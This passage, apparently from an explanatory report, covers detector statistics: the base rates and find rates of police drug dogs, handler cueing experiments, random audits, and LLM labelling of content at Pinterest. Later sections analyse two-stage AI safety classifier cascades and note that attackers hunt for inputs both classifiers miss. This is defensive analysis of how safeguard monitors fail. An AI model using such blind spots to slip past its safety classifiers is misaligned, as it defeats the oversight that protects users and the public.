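The figures for all 94,000 searches after an alert suggest how much this selection matters. About 23% of the searches that were not strip searches found drugs, compared with 40% of the strip searches. This comparison is approximate because the two sets of figures cover slightly different periods. Strip searches are also more thorough, which could account for part of the difference. From 2018 to 2023, the number of strip searches after an alert fell by 71%, but the number that found drugs fell by only 41%,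 so the find rate doubled. That could happen without any change in the dogs if officers became more selective.

The searches on other grounds are a poor comparison too. Between 2015 and 2016, their number rose from 5,110 to 13,707, while the number that found drugs rose only from 881 to 927. Redfern Legal Centre links the high totals from 2016 through 2018 to a quota system for personal searches. Officers with a quota to meet are likely to search people on weak suspicion, which would make the dogs look better by comparison. Some of these searches may also have been for weapons or stolen goods, in which case finding no drugs was not a failure.

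For later years, a reader can start with NSW Parliament's *4984* (2026), a question in which Faehrmann asked for the strip search totals and finds for 2024 and 2025, and which the police minister answered on 3 March 2026. In October, Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *NSW Greens Propose to End the Warrantless Use of Drug Dogs* (2026) reported that Faehrmann was introducing a bill to stop police using the dogs without a warrant in places open to the public.

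### Roadside searches in the United States

The best-known American figures come from a 2011 analysis by Dan Hinkel and Joe Mahr of the *Chicago Tribune*, which NACDL and ACLU cite in their brief. Hinkel and Mahr used Illinois Department of Transportation records of traffic stops by several suburban police departments from 2007 to 2009. Officers found drugs or drug paraphernalia after 44% of all alerts, but after only 27% of alerts involving Hispanic drivers. In one department, the rate for Hispanic drivers was 8%.

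The lower rate for Hispanic drivers has at least two possible explanations, which can't be distinguished using the find rate alone. Suppose dogs alert on 90% of cars with drugs and 20% of cars without. A find rate of 44% then means that about 15% of the cars they sniffed held drugs. The rate would fall to 27% if only 7.6% of the Hispanic drivers' cars held drugs, for example because police brought dogs to those cars on weaker suspicion. It would also fall to 27% if 15% of those cars held drugs but the dogs alerted on 43% of the ones without, perhaps because the handlers expected a find and influenced the dogs. A department would need to change how it chooses cars in the first case, and how it trains its handlers in the second.

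An even lower figure in the brief comes from *Merrett v. Moore* (1995). Florida police stopped about 1,330 cars at roadblocks over two days and led a dog around each one. If the dog alerted, they brought a second dog and searched the car only if both alerted. The dogs alerted to 28 cars, and police made one arrest for possessing drugs.

NACDL and ACLU conclude that about 96% of the alerts were false, which is correct only if the officers arrested everyone they found with drugs. Their brief also supports a defendant challenging a dog's alert, so they had reason to choose examples unfavourable to dogs. Even so, the contrast with Illinois is not surprising, because the base rate at the roadblock was probably much lower. A roadblock stops every driver, whereas officers who call a dog to a single car may already suspect its driver.

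### People who drew no alert

In New South Wales, 74% of the dogs' alerts led to searches that found nothing (7,547 searches), but this is not the dogs' false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate is 7,547 divided by the number of people without drugs whom the dogs sniffed, which police never recorded. The Ombudsman's observers noted only that dogs passed large numbers of people without alerting. Police did not search those people, so nobody knows how many were carrying drugs.

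Every row of the table fits the same record of 2,664 finds and 7,547 fruitless searches, assuming that the searches missed no drugs. The record alone therefore cannot establish how many were screened or how sensitive the detector was. The table's values for both are invented.

| People screened | Sensitivity | People carrying drugs | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 2,960 | 7.8% | 12 |
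| 100,000 | 30% | 8,880 | 8.3% | 3.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 2,960 | 0.76% | 119 |
| 1,000,000 | 30% | 8,880 | 0.76% | 39 |

The same find rate could come from a dog whose alerts are only modestly informative or from a very accurate dog that works among people who rarely carry drugs.

Two submissions to the Ombudsman judged the find rate without this information and reached opposite conclusions. A scientist argued that the first-year rate of 27% was not much better than chance, because a national survey had found that 35.5% of people in their twenties had used illegal drugs in the past year. But most people who use drugs in a given year will not have any on them on a particular evening. A police command in western Sydney called the 27% impressive because only about 3% of random breath tests catch a drunk driver, but that is the base rate of a different offence. The useful comparison is with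 the share of people carrying drugs among those who drew no alert.

Recording how many people the dogs screened would have made the false-alarm rate much easier to estimate, because in the table that rate depends heavily on the number screened and hardly at all on the sensitivity. The Florida police did count the cars, so their false-alarm rate can be estimated. If the 27 cars that led to no arrest were clean, and few of the other cars held drugs, the rate was about 27 ÷ 1,330, or 2%. That is low for a dog, even with a second dog to confirm each alert, so the alerts probably led to few arrests mainly because few drivers had drugs. The count does not show how many cars with drugs the dogs missed, because police let the other 1,302 cars go.

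The operator of an AI screen should always know how many cases the screen scored, but unflagged cases go unchecked unless someone decides to review them.

### Residual odour and the definition of the target

New South Wales Police did not accept that their dogs were wrong three-quarters of the time. In about 59% of the searches that found nothing, the person admitted to some contact with drugs, usually cannabis. The police argued that the dog had smelled traces of the drug, and they counted these alerts as correct. The Police Association, the officers' union, went further and counted every alert as correct except those where the person denied any contact. It put the share of correct alerts at about 80%, although the NSW Ombudsman's counts give 76%.

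| What counts as a correct alert | Correct alerts | Share of 10,211 |
|---|---|---|
| Police found drugs | 2,664 | 26% |
| Police found drugs, or the person admitted some contact with drugs | 7,120 | 70% |
| Anything except a search that found nothing on a person who denied contact | 7,758 | 76% |

Police find drugs in about one search in four, whether they describe the dog as 26% or 76% accurate. The higher figures count an alert as correct if the odour was present, even if the drug was not.

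The evidence for those higher figures is also weak. In an audit of police reports, the Ombudsman found that in 21% of the admissions, the person said only that they had been, or might have been, near other people smoking. The police said they knew of no scientific evidence that dogs would respond to this. Other people admitted to using drugs weeks, months or more than a year earlier, which is unlikely to explain an alert.

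Another problem is that nobody asked the same questions of people who drew no alert. Suppose that 5% of a crowd carry drugs, and that 59% of the others would admit to some contact with drugs if an officer was about to search them. A dog that sat down beside people at random would be right 61% of the time by the police definition. Admissions are evidence that the dogs work only if people the dogs pass by are less likely to make them when questioned in the same way.

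Residual odour is a plausible explanation for many of the alerts, and dogs can smell traces too small for an officer to find. The problem is using a figure for odour to defend a search for drugs. Florida and the US government made a similar argument in *Florida v. Harris*, saying that alerts without a find were probably responses to residual odour. The NACDL and the ACLU replied that this was speculation in any particular case, and that a dog with a history of alerting to old odours is a worse guide to where drugs are now.

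If residual odour is the main cause of fruitless searches, better training might reduce them. The Ombudsman recommended training the dogs to ignore cannabis smoke, other residual scents and prescription drugs. The police refused, replying that a dog cannot tell its handler how much of an odour it has found. But according to the NACDL and ACLU, the US Customs Service trains its dogs not to alert to residual odours.

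Queensland chose another solution and left cannabis out of the training of its public screening dogs, because the smell lingers on clothes. The same choice in New South Wales would have greatly reduced the number of finds, since cannabis was present in 84% of the cases where police found drugs. Whether that is a loss depends on the purpose of the screening. The New South Wales law was meant to catch suppliers, and the Ombudsman could not identify a single successful prosecution of a cannabis supplier that began with a dog's alert.

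Unchecked alerts can also affect a dog's later behaviour. The police told the Ombudsman that handlers fed a dog only after the person confirmed having drugs, but observers saw that handlers usually fed the dog after each alert. A dog that gets food either way has no reason to become more selective. A company would make the same mistake if it retrained a classifier on the classifier's own flags and treated them all as correct.

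### Checking unflagged cases at random

The direct way to find out what a detector misses is to check some of the cases it passed. The operator has to choose them at random, because staff who pick cases that look suspicious will find more targets than are typical. An audit could work as follows:

1. Log every case that the detector screens, whether or not it raises an alert.
2. Let a computer draw a random sample of the unflagged cases, and another of the flagged cases if there are too many to check them all.
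3. Mix the two samples and hide which cases were flagged, so that this does not influence the people checking them.
4. Apply the same definition of the target and the same thoroughness to every case.

Police often cannot audit a detector by searching people at random. The New South Wales Ombudsman points out that an officer there needs a reasonable suspicion to search someone, so a random search would be unlawful. Asking for volunteers would not solve the problem, because anyone carrying drugs is likely to refuse. A force could run audits only where officers may lawfully search everyone or everything. Elsewhere, it would have to estimate how often dogs miss drugs from controlled trials with hidden drugs. An AI company can usually reread a stored conversation without stopping anyone, although it still has to consider the user's privacy.

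If the audit finds no targets, that does not mean there are none. Suppose that a share *p* of the unflagged cases contain the target. The chance that a random sample of *n* cases includes none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

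p ≈ 3/n

If 300 random checks of unflagged cases find nothing, up to about 1% of those cases could still contain the target. If 3,000 checks find nothing, the limit is about 0.1%.

Those limits are low as rates, but they can still allow many missed cases when the total number of cases is large. Suppose a misuse screen checks a million conversations and flags 10,000, of which reviewers confirm 2,000 as misuse. The table shows what an audit of the other 990,000 could establish if it found no misuse.

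| Unflagged conversations checked | Upper limit on the share with misuse | Upper limit on missed conversations | Sensitivity is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 9,900 | 17% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 67% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 99 | 95% |

When the audit does find targets, their share of the sample gives an estimate of the total number missed. Three bad conversations in a sample of 3,000 would suggest about 990 misses in all, but with so few found, the true number could plausibly be from about 200 to 2,900.

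Plain random checks work badly for extremely rare targets. If ten of the million conversations were bad and the screen missed all ten, an audit of 30,000 would find none of them about 74% of the time. The operator can improve the odds by sampling more heavily from the unflagged cases with the highest scores, then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

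Sometimes an operator knows how often a detector flags cases but can't check enough of them to count the targets. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published a way to estimate the base rate from the flag rate if the detector's error rates are known. Their method starts from the flag rate as it appears in the earlier PPV formula:

flag rate = sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)

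Rearranging this gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

base rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The numerator removes the flags that would occur even if there were no targets, and the denominator adjusts for the targets that the detector misses.

Suppose a screen flags 1% of cases and has a sensitivity of 0.90. The estimated base rate depends on its false-alarm rate as follows:

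| Assumed false-alarm rate | Calculation | Estimated base rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.005 ÷ 0.895 | 0.56% | 50% |
| 0.8% | 0.002 ÷ 0.892 | 0.22% | 20% |
| 0.9% | 0.001 ÷ 0.891 | 0.11% | 10% |
| 1.0% | 0 ÷ 0.890 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1% | −0.001 ÷ 0.889 | −0.11% | impossible |

Lowering the assumed false-alarm rate from 0.9% to 0.8% doubles the estimate. Sensitivity matters much less. At a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, lowering the sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the estimate only from 0.11% to 0.13%. A negative estimate means that at least one of the inputs is wrong, perhaps because the clean cases in the test were harder than those in practice.

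For rare targets, the correction is therefore useful only if the operator knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. Measuring a rate of 0.9% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 34,000 clean cases, and even then the estimated base rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.22%.

If reviewers can reliably tell whether a flag is right, checking flags takes far less work. Suppose they check 400 random flags and find that 40 are right. The share of flags that are right is then 10%, give or take about 3 percentage points. Right flags make up 0.1% of all cases. Dividing that by the sensitivity of 0.90 gives a base rate of 0.11%, with a range of about 0.08% to 0.14%. The estimate depends on the sensitivity, which the operator has to get from a test or an audit of unflagged cases.

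### When the checker also makes mistakes

Few operators can afford to have people read tens of thousands of random cases, so some now use AI models as checkers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. The system estimates the share of each day's views that went to content that breaks a particular rule. User reports are a poor substitute, because many people do not report harmful content, especially if they were looking for it.

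The system draws a random sample of the content that people viewed that day. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. To keep the risk score from biasing the estimate, the system gives less weight to items that were more likely to be drawn. If two items had the same number of views but one was ten times as likely to be drawn, that one counts for a tenth as much. In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone. A large language model then decides whether each sampled item breaks the rule.

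The labelling model also makes mistakes, and its false positives matter most when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a rule that 0.1% of views violate. Suppose the labeller catches 90% of violations and wrongly marks 0.1% of acceptable content. In a million views, it would mark 900 of the 1,000 violations and about 999 of the 999,000 acceptable views. The measured rate would be 0.19%, almost twice the true rate.

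When violations are rare, missed violations affect the measured rate less than false alarms do. If the same labeller caught only 50% of violations, the measured rate would fall to 0.15%. If it wrongly marked 0.5% of acceptable content instead of 0.1%, the measured rate would rise to 0.59%. But if 10% of views broke the rule, the original labeller would measure 9.1%, and nearly all of the error would come from missed violations.

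False positives can also hide real changes. If the true rate in this example doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the measured rate would rise from 0.19% to 0.28%, an increase of only 47%. A change in the labeller could also look like a sudden increase in bad content. When Pinterest's figures jump, staff rerun the labeller on the same items and ask experts to examine those that contributed most to the rise.

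Dobi and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen correction only when the labeller's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when its disagreement with human reviewers is large enough to be mistaken for a trend. To estimate the labeller's errors, they have people review a random part of the daily sample. They draw this part with the same probabilities as the rest, since a convenient set of test cases might be easier or harder to judge than what users see. They need mostly acceptable cases, because measuring a small false-positive rate takes many of them.

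Pinterest also faces a version of the residual odour problem. Experts who review the labeller's false positives usually find borderline material rather than harmless content. Pinterest counts these items as errors because the metric is supposed to follow the written rule, whereas the New South Wales Police counted alerts as successes when people admitted contact with drugs.

Human reviewers are not a perfect standard either. In one policy area, a majority vote of three AI labels had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single trained reviewer's, so the reviewer's rate must have been at least 2.7%. At that rate, a reviewer checking content of which 0.1% breaks the rule would wrongly flag about 30 items for every real violation found. The test set may have contained many more borderline cases than ordinary content does, so the reviewer's rate in daily work could be much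 lower. Pinterest keeps the absolute figures confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much labelling errors affect its results.

The same problem would arise in an audit of the misuse screen described earlier. If an AI labeller with a false-positive rate of 0.1% checked 30,000 unflagged conversations, it would report about 30 missed cases even if the screen had missed nothing. The operator can catch most of these errors by having several people reread the reported conversations. To find out what the labeller overlooked, the operator would also need people to read a random sample of the conversations it passed.

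## Combining an alert with other grounds for suspicion

Police often bring a dog to a car because they already suspect the driver, and an AI company may send a message to a second classifier because a first one flagged it. In both cases, we can use the odds form of Bayes' theorem to multiply the two signals' likelihood ratios only if the second signal is as informative about cases that drew the first signal as it is about cases in general.

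Suppose that 2% of the cars on a road carry drugs, so the odds are 1 to 49. An officer is five times as likely to suspect a car with drugs as a car without, so suspicion raises the odds to 5 to 49, a probability of about 9%. If a dog with a likelihood ratio of 18 then alerts, the odds rise to 90 to 49, or about 65%. But if the dog is partly responding to its handler's suspicion, it may be only twice as likely to alert on a suspected car with drugs as on a suspected car without. The odds are then 10 to 49, or about 17%.

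The dog can have an overall ratio of 18 in both cases. The table assumes 10,000 cars and an officer who suspects half of those with drugs and a tenth of the others. The dog alerts on 90% of the cars with drugs and, on average, 5% of the clean ones.

| | Cars with drugs | Alerts on them | Clean cars | Alerts on them if the dog is independent | Alerts on them if the dog mirrors suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
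| **Suspected** | 100 | 90 | 980 | 49 | 441 |
| **Not suspected** | 100 | 90 | 8,820 | 441 | 49 |
| **All** | 200 | 180 | 9,800 | 490 | 490 |

Both dogs give 490 false alerts, but the mirroring dog gives most of them on cars the officer already suspects. Among suspected cars, 90 of 139 alerts are right if the dog is independent, and 90 of 531 are right if it mirrors the officer. An agency that knew only the dog's overall error rates could not tell which figure applied.

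Statisticians call the condition for multiplying the two general ratios conditional independence. Among cars with drugs, the dog must be equally likely to alert whether or not the officer suspects the car, and the same must be true among clean cars. The two signals may still agree often, because both respond to drugs. If the condition fails, the calculation needs a different second ratio:

odds after both = odds before × ratio for suspicion × ratio for an alert among suspected cars

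The condition can also fail without mirroring, when the two signals share a cause. If an officer suspects a car because it smells of cannabis, and the dog alerts to the same lingering smell, the alert adds little to what the officer already knew.

A dog that alerts on every car, whether or not it contains drugs, has a ratio of 1. Reason, a US magazine, describes a police dog called Karma that alerted on every car it sniffed at the roadside. Lex, a dog in Illinois, alerted on 93% of cars and was wrong more than 40% of the time. If the 40% is a share of alerts and the searches missed nothing, Lex alerted on at most 56 cars with drugs and at least 37 clean cars out of every 100. In the best case for Lex, the other seven cars were all clean, so it alerted on every car with drugs and 37 of the 44 clean cars. Its ratio would therefore be at most about 1.2.

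Gunnar Fulmer, a police dog handler in Walla Walla, Washington, gave a similar figure in a 2017 NPR report carried by WSIU. He said that officers mainly use dogs to confirm what they already suspect, and that the dogs alert about 99% of the time. If nearly all the cars they sniff contain drugs, the dogs may be accurate, but the officers hardly needed them. If only half do, the ratio is about 1.02.

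### An experiment with nothing to find

Handlers can pass their suspicion to a dog without meaning to. The classic case of such cueing is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to answer sums by tapping its hoof but was responding to small movements of the people watching.

In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) tested whether handlers' beliefs affect their dogs' alerts. They recruited 18 teams certified to detect drugs, explosives or both. The dogs had two to seven years of experience, according to UC Davis (2011), where the researchers worked. The teams searched four rooms in a church that was unlikely ever to have held drugs or explosives. The researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three targets, and that in two of the rooms a piece of red paper marked a target's location.

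In fact, no room contained a target, so every alert was wrong. One room had neither paper nor decoys. Another had only the paper, and a third had only hidden decoys (sausage and tennis balls) to attract the dogs. The fourth had both, with the paper marking where a decoy was hidden. Each team searched every room twice, for five minutes each time and in varying order, while an observer who did not know the set-up recorded where the handler reported an alert.

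The handlers reported 225 alerts in 144 searches, and only 15% of the searches ended without one. The average number of alerts did not differ between the four conditions, but searches without any alert were more common in the rooms without paper. In the rooms with paper, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than elsewhere, and the paper influenced where they reported alerts more than the sausage and tennis balls did.

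The experiment is therefore good evidence that a handler's belief can change where false alerts occur. It is weaker evidence that belief causes more of them, because the handlers had reason to expect targets in all four rooms and no comparison group expected clean rooms. Some later writers overlook this limitation, including DeChant and colleagues, who write that more false alerts occurred when handlers believed a target was present.

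A change in which cars get false alerts can make an alert much weaker evidence against a suspect, even if the total number of false alerts stays the same. The mirroring dog in the table gives no more false alerts overall than the independent one, but it gives nine times as many on suspected cars.

### Objections to the experiment

The researchers did not film the searches, so nobody can check whether the dogs gave false alerts or the handlers reported alerts that the dogs had not given. Ensminger and Papet (2011), in *Cueing and Probable Cause*, call this decision curious, since the rooms would have been easy to film. Anyone trying to correct the problem needs to know which error occurred, because a dog that responds to its handler needs different training from a handler who misreads the dog. The distinction matters less when judging how much an alert proves, because either error makes the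 alert weaker evidence.

Ensminger and Papet also suspect that some dogs smelled real traces. At the start of each day, an experimenter briefly put a metal box of marijuana samples and a canvas bag of gunpowder samples inside the door of each room, so that the handlers would believe the story. The bag held about 170 grams of gunpowder, much more than the one to ten grams many trainers use. The rooms also contained art supplies and a first-aid kit, and earlier dogs may have left saliva there.

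These traces could account for some of the 225 alerts. They do not easily explain why the alerts clustered at the red paper, or why no dog alerted around the door where the containers had stood. The researchers did not test the dogs in a room that had never held the samples, which would have settled whether traces caused the alerts.

Cynthia Otto, who runs a working-dog centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that people also objected to the study because they felt it had tricked the handlers. Lit could not get handlers to cooperate in further research and called the study "a real career-ender".

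Misleading the handlers was the only way to give them a strong false belief, but it limits how far the result applies to ordinary stops. Ensminger and Papet compare the experiment to telling a handler that someone under constant surveillance drove off with a pound of marijuana and got out of the car without it. An officer with a vague hunch about a driver expects a find less strongly than that handler would, so a hunch could have a smaller effect.

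Lit did not conclude that the teams were unable to find drugs. None of the rooms contained targets, so the experiment could not measure sensitivity or a likelihood ratio. The ratio of 2 in the example above is an illustration, not an estimate from her results.

### Later tests of handler knowledge

DeChant and colleagues tested a milder expectation without deceiving anyone. They had 20 professional teams and 39 sport teams search three areas, the last of which was empty. They told half the handlers that there were exactly two targets and one empty area, and told the others only that there were three areas. The two groups gave false alerts in the empty area about equally often.

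This is weak evidence against the earlier result. Handlers who knew about the empty area reported the same expectation of finding something there as the other handlers. Many teams had missed a target in the first two areas, so even informed handlers could reasonably think one remained. The groups were also small, with only ten professional teams each. Eight of the 20 teams gave false alerts in the last area, and by a standard exact test, the difference between groups would have been statistically significant only if those eight had split at least seven to one.

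What the handlers knew changed how the sport teams searched. Uninformed handlers spent 69 seconds longer in the empty area than informed ones, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often. But expectation cannot explain every false alert. Eight sport handlers had been told there were only two targets and had already found both, but two of them still reported an alert in the empty area.

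*is your k9 nose work dog working you* (2014), a post on a blog for scent-sport handlers, describes a possible failed replication. In a test published on Roger Abrantes's blog in 2012, the dogs reportedly found the target scents regardless of their handlers' beliefs. False alerts rose when handlers expected a target, but the increase was not statistically significant. Handlers' expectations may have no effect on false alerts, or the test may have been too small to detect one. This second-hand account does not give enough figures to tell which.

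Cueing can also produce a correct alert. In *Feasibility study on using a detection dog to localize hibernacula*, researchers used a dog to find the winter shelters of adders that carried radio transmitters. At one of two sites, the dog indicated the right place, but the handler had knowledge from an earlier survey and had unintentionally directed it there. The researchers counted only the alert at the other site as independent. A handler whose suspicions are usually right can build a good record of finds by cueing the dog, even if the dog contributes nothing.

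Blind testing removes some of these influences. In a single-blind test, the handler does not know where the targets are, but the evaluator does. Lazarowski and colleagues warn that the evaluator's behaviour can reveal the location to the dog and the handler. In a double-blind test, nobody present knows where the targets are, as in a real search.

DeChant and colleagues found similar accuracy when the evaluator watched the search and when she faced a wall. That is reassuring about a careful evaluator, but she was a researcher trained to avoid cueing, and she knew the target's location even while facing the wall. Both searches contained a target, so the comparison provides no evidence about alerts in rooms without one.

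The Pacific Northwest Police Detection Dog Association has a stricter certification test. Fred Helfers, the retired handler who designed it, rolls dice to decide which suitcases or cars will hold drugs, and nobody in the room during the test knows the result. Sometimes several searches in a row have no drugs to find. Helfers recalled new teams failing such a sequence because the handlers kept searching the car and perhaps saw something that was not there.

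A team that passes this test has shown it can search neutrally when the handler has no information. That does not guarantee neutrality at the roadside, where the handler may know why the driver is suspected.

### Algorithms that choose which cars to stop

The first suspicion may come from an algorithm rather than an officer. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the US Border Patrol scans licence plates across the country and uses an algorithm to flag vehicles whose origin, destination and route look suspicious. Agents may then ask local police to stop the car. The stop may not involve a dog.

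If a dog then sniffs the flagged cars, the dog's alerts can be more reliable because more of those cars carry drugs. Suppose one car in 1,000 carries drugs and the algorithm has a likelihood ratio of 5. About 0.5% of flagged cars then carry drugs. If the dog has a likelihood ratio of 18 and its errors are independent of the algorithm's, about 8% of the flagged cars it alerts on carry drugs, compared with 1.8% of the cars it would alert on without the algorithm. If the dog's ratio among flagged cars is only 2, the figure is about 1%.

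Which of these applies depends partly on what the handler knows. If the handler has heard only that the driver was speeding, the flag cannot influence the search. A handler who has heard that intelligence points to this car is more like the handlers who saw the red paper.

Officers can also count the same fact twice when the alert comes from an algorithm. If the algorithm flags a car because of its unusual route, and the officer cites that route as a separate ground for suspicion, the second ground adds nothing. The officer would need a fact the algorithm had not used, such as the driver's implausible answer about what is in the boot.

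A find rate for such stops would measure the algorithm, the officers and any dog together. To separate their contributions, the agency would also need to know what was in the flagged cars that the dog did not alert to. Without that information, it could not tell whether a high find rate was due entirely to the algorithm.

### Alerts as inputs to a score

An agency could also combine an alert with other facts in a risk score. The examples here and under the next heading are hypothetical.

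Suppose a customs service adds up points for a dog's alert, an officer's suspicion and a previous search. If the points are logarithms of likelihood ratios, adding them is the same as multiplying the ratios. In the first example, a score that used the general ratios of 5 and 18 would give a 65% chance of drugs, even if the true chance was 17%.

A statistical model trained on past searches could show that an alert raises suspicion by only a factor of 2. Its training data would have to include suspected cars with and without an alert, and what each car actually contained. A police force whose dogs alert on 99% of the cars they sniff would have almost no data on cars without an alert.

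A recorded alert may also raise the driver's score at the next border crossing, even if officers found nothing. The higher score leads to another sniff, and a handler who sees the score has a reason to expect drugs. One false alert could then contribute to several grounds for suspicion that appear separate.

### Alerts as training labels

A developer might instead train a classifier to predict which cars or travellers a dog would alert on, using past alerts as labels. If 25% of alerts led to a find, roughly the rate for the New South Wales dogs, up to three in four positive labels would be wrong.

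A classifier can still be useful with this many wrong labels. Suppose the dog alerts on 90% of cars with drugs and 5% of clean cars, regardless of the car's other features. If 2% of one type of car and 10% of another carry drugs, the dog will alert on 6.7% of the first type and 13.5% of the second. A classifier that learned these alert rates perfectly would still rank the second type higher. Its scores would overstate the chance that a car carries drugs, but the developer could correct them with the Rogan–Gladen formula. The label errors behave like random noise, so a larger training set reduces their effect.

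Errors that follow the handler's suspicion do not average out. Suppose 2% of drivers in each of two groups carry drugs, but the dogs alert on 5% of clean cars in the first group and 20% in the second because handlers are more suspicious of the second. The alert rates are then 6.7% and 21.4%. The classifier would rate the second group as about three times as risky, although both carry drugs equally often, and more data would only increase its confidence in that rating.

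Testing the classifier against further alerts would not expose the error, because the test labels would have the same bias. Finds are better labels than alerts, but they exist only for people the police searched. Pollanen cites related work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who showed in 2016 that predictive policing models trained on arrest data reproduce patterns of over-policing.

### Two-stage AI screens

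AI companies combine classifiers mainly to save money. In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate, more expensive one. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cascades for blocking requests for help with weapons of mass destruction.

In the earlier version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Average compute was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of what running the second classifier on everything would take. Many false alarms were acceptable at the first stage because a flag there led to a second check, not a refusal. The researchers set its threshold low enough to pass on the vast majority of known attacks.

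The later version uses a linear probe as its first stage. A probe is a simple formula applied to the numbers that the main model already computes as it reads and writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the cases it received.

How much a second classifier improves accuracy depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the table, a hypothetical first classifier flags 99% of attacks and 10% of harmless messages. The second, used alone, flags 90% of attacks and 0.5% of harmless messages. One message in 10,000 is an attack. Both cascades block a message only if both classifiers flag it, and in each, the second classifier catches 90% of the attacks the first one flags.

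| System | Attacks blocked | Harmless messages blocked | Likelihood ratio | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second classifier alone | 90% | 0.5% | 180 | 1.8% |
| Cascade, false alarms independent | 89% | 0.05% | 1,782 | 15% |
| Cascade, second classifier's false alarms all among those of the first | 89% | 0.5% | 178 | 1.8% |

In the last row, the first stage saves money but doesn't raise the PPV. This could happen if both classifiers flag the same harmless chemistry questions. A harmless question that the first classifier flags would then be much more likely to cause a false alarm at the second.

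If the first stage of the cascade misses an attack, the second stage never sees it. To catch more attacks, an operator can run both classifiers on every message and block any that either one flags. If each classifier misses 10% of attacks independently, together they miss only 1%, but if they miss the same attacks, they still miss 10%. Attackers also look for messages that get past both, so two classifiers that seem independent on old attacks may miss the same new ones.

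Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores of three classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to defeat the safeguards. Two of the classifiers were separate language models that read the text, and the third was a probe. The larger language model's scores correlated less closely with the probe's than with the smaller language model's. Pairing the larger model with the probe also stopped more attacks than pairing it with the smaller one, although the probe needed far less computation. All three classifiers were trained on similar data, so the gain probably came from the probe's access to different information about the exchange.

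The comparison covers attempted attacks, so it is better evidence about shared misses than about shared false alarms. It may slightly overstate how well the combinations perform, because the researchers chose each pair's weighting on the same data they used to test it. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language models did.

The final system averages the two classifiers' scores on a logarithmic odds scale, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the language model. If both scores correspond to odds of 9 to 1, the average is also 9 to 1. If the system instead started from even odds and treated the scores as independent evidence, it would multiply them and get 81 to 1. Averaging is sensible for overlapping signals, and the system only needs a score to compare with a threshold, not a true probability.

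### Heavier surveillance of one group

Separate records about a person can also share a cause, such as how closely the police watch that person's neighbourhood. Pollanen models a risk score that counts administrative markers, like past arrests and missed court dates, and flags anyone with enough of them. In his model, heavier policing of one group lowers the score's PPV for that group, even if both groups offend equally often.

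His numerical example uses ten possible markers and assumes that 3% of each group would commit a violent offence. Future offenders have the same pattern of markers in both groups. Among everyone else, each marker is present in 15% of those in the less policed group and 35% of those in the more policed group, because more contact with the police creates more records.

| | Less policed group | More policed group |
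|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 3% | 3% |
| Sensitivity | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| PPV | 64% | 11% |

The markers are a little more than twice as common among non-offenders in the second group, but the false-alarm rate is about 13 times as high. A person needs several markers to reach the threshold, so a modest increase in how common each one is greatly increases the chance of having enough. Pollanen proves that, in a simplified version with independent markers, the gap between the two false-alarm rates grows exponentially with the number of markers. Adding more data of the same kind therefore makes the disparity worse.

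An earlier example by Pollanen shows the same effect in numbers of people. Two neighbourhoods each have 100,000 innocent residents, and a system flags anyone who matches at least three of 100 suspicious attributes. A resident's chance of matching any given attribute is 0.5% in one neighbourhood and 2% in the other. The system falsely flags about 1,400 people in the first neighbourhood and about 32,300 in the second, 23 times as many.

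These results depend on the assumption that heavier policing adds markers mainly to people who would not offend. If it also adds markers to future offenders, sensitivity rises in the more policed group and offsets part of the loss in PPV. When Pollanen tests a case in which sensitivity rises to about 72%, the gap in PPV shrinks only from about sixfold to fivefold.

Real data from the COMPAS risk tool fit the pattern. In Broward County, Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants, and their false-alarm rate for violence was 2.9 times as high. Pollanen presents this as an illustration. It does not prove the cause, because it is impossible to tell from the records how much of the difference in risk factors came from policing.

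Checking a score against arrest records may hide the problem. If police are more likely to detect and arrest offenders in one group, more of the flags on that group will appear correct. A PPV measured from arrests could then look similar for both groups even if a smaller share of the people flagged in that group had offended.

A stricter threshold for the more policed group would reduce its false alarms but also miss more offenders. In Pollanen's simplified model, no threshold gives that group a higher likelihood ratio than the best available for the other group. A better remedy is to leave out markers that mostly record police attention, or to find evidence that does not depend on that attention.

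### Keeping the second look independent

The simplest precaution is to hide the first signal from the person or system that provides the second. An officer can ask for a dog without telling the handler which car is under suspicion, or why. In a car park, the handler can search a row of five cars while the officer, the only person who knows which one is the suspect's, stands out of sight. A dog that alerts on one of the five at random has a one in five chance of picking the suspect's car.

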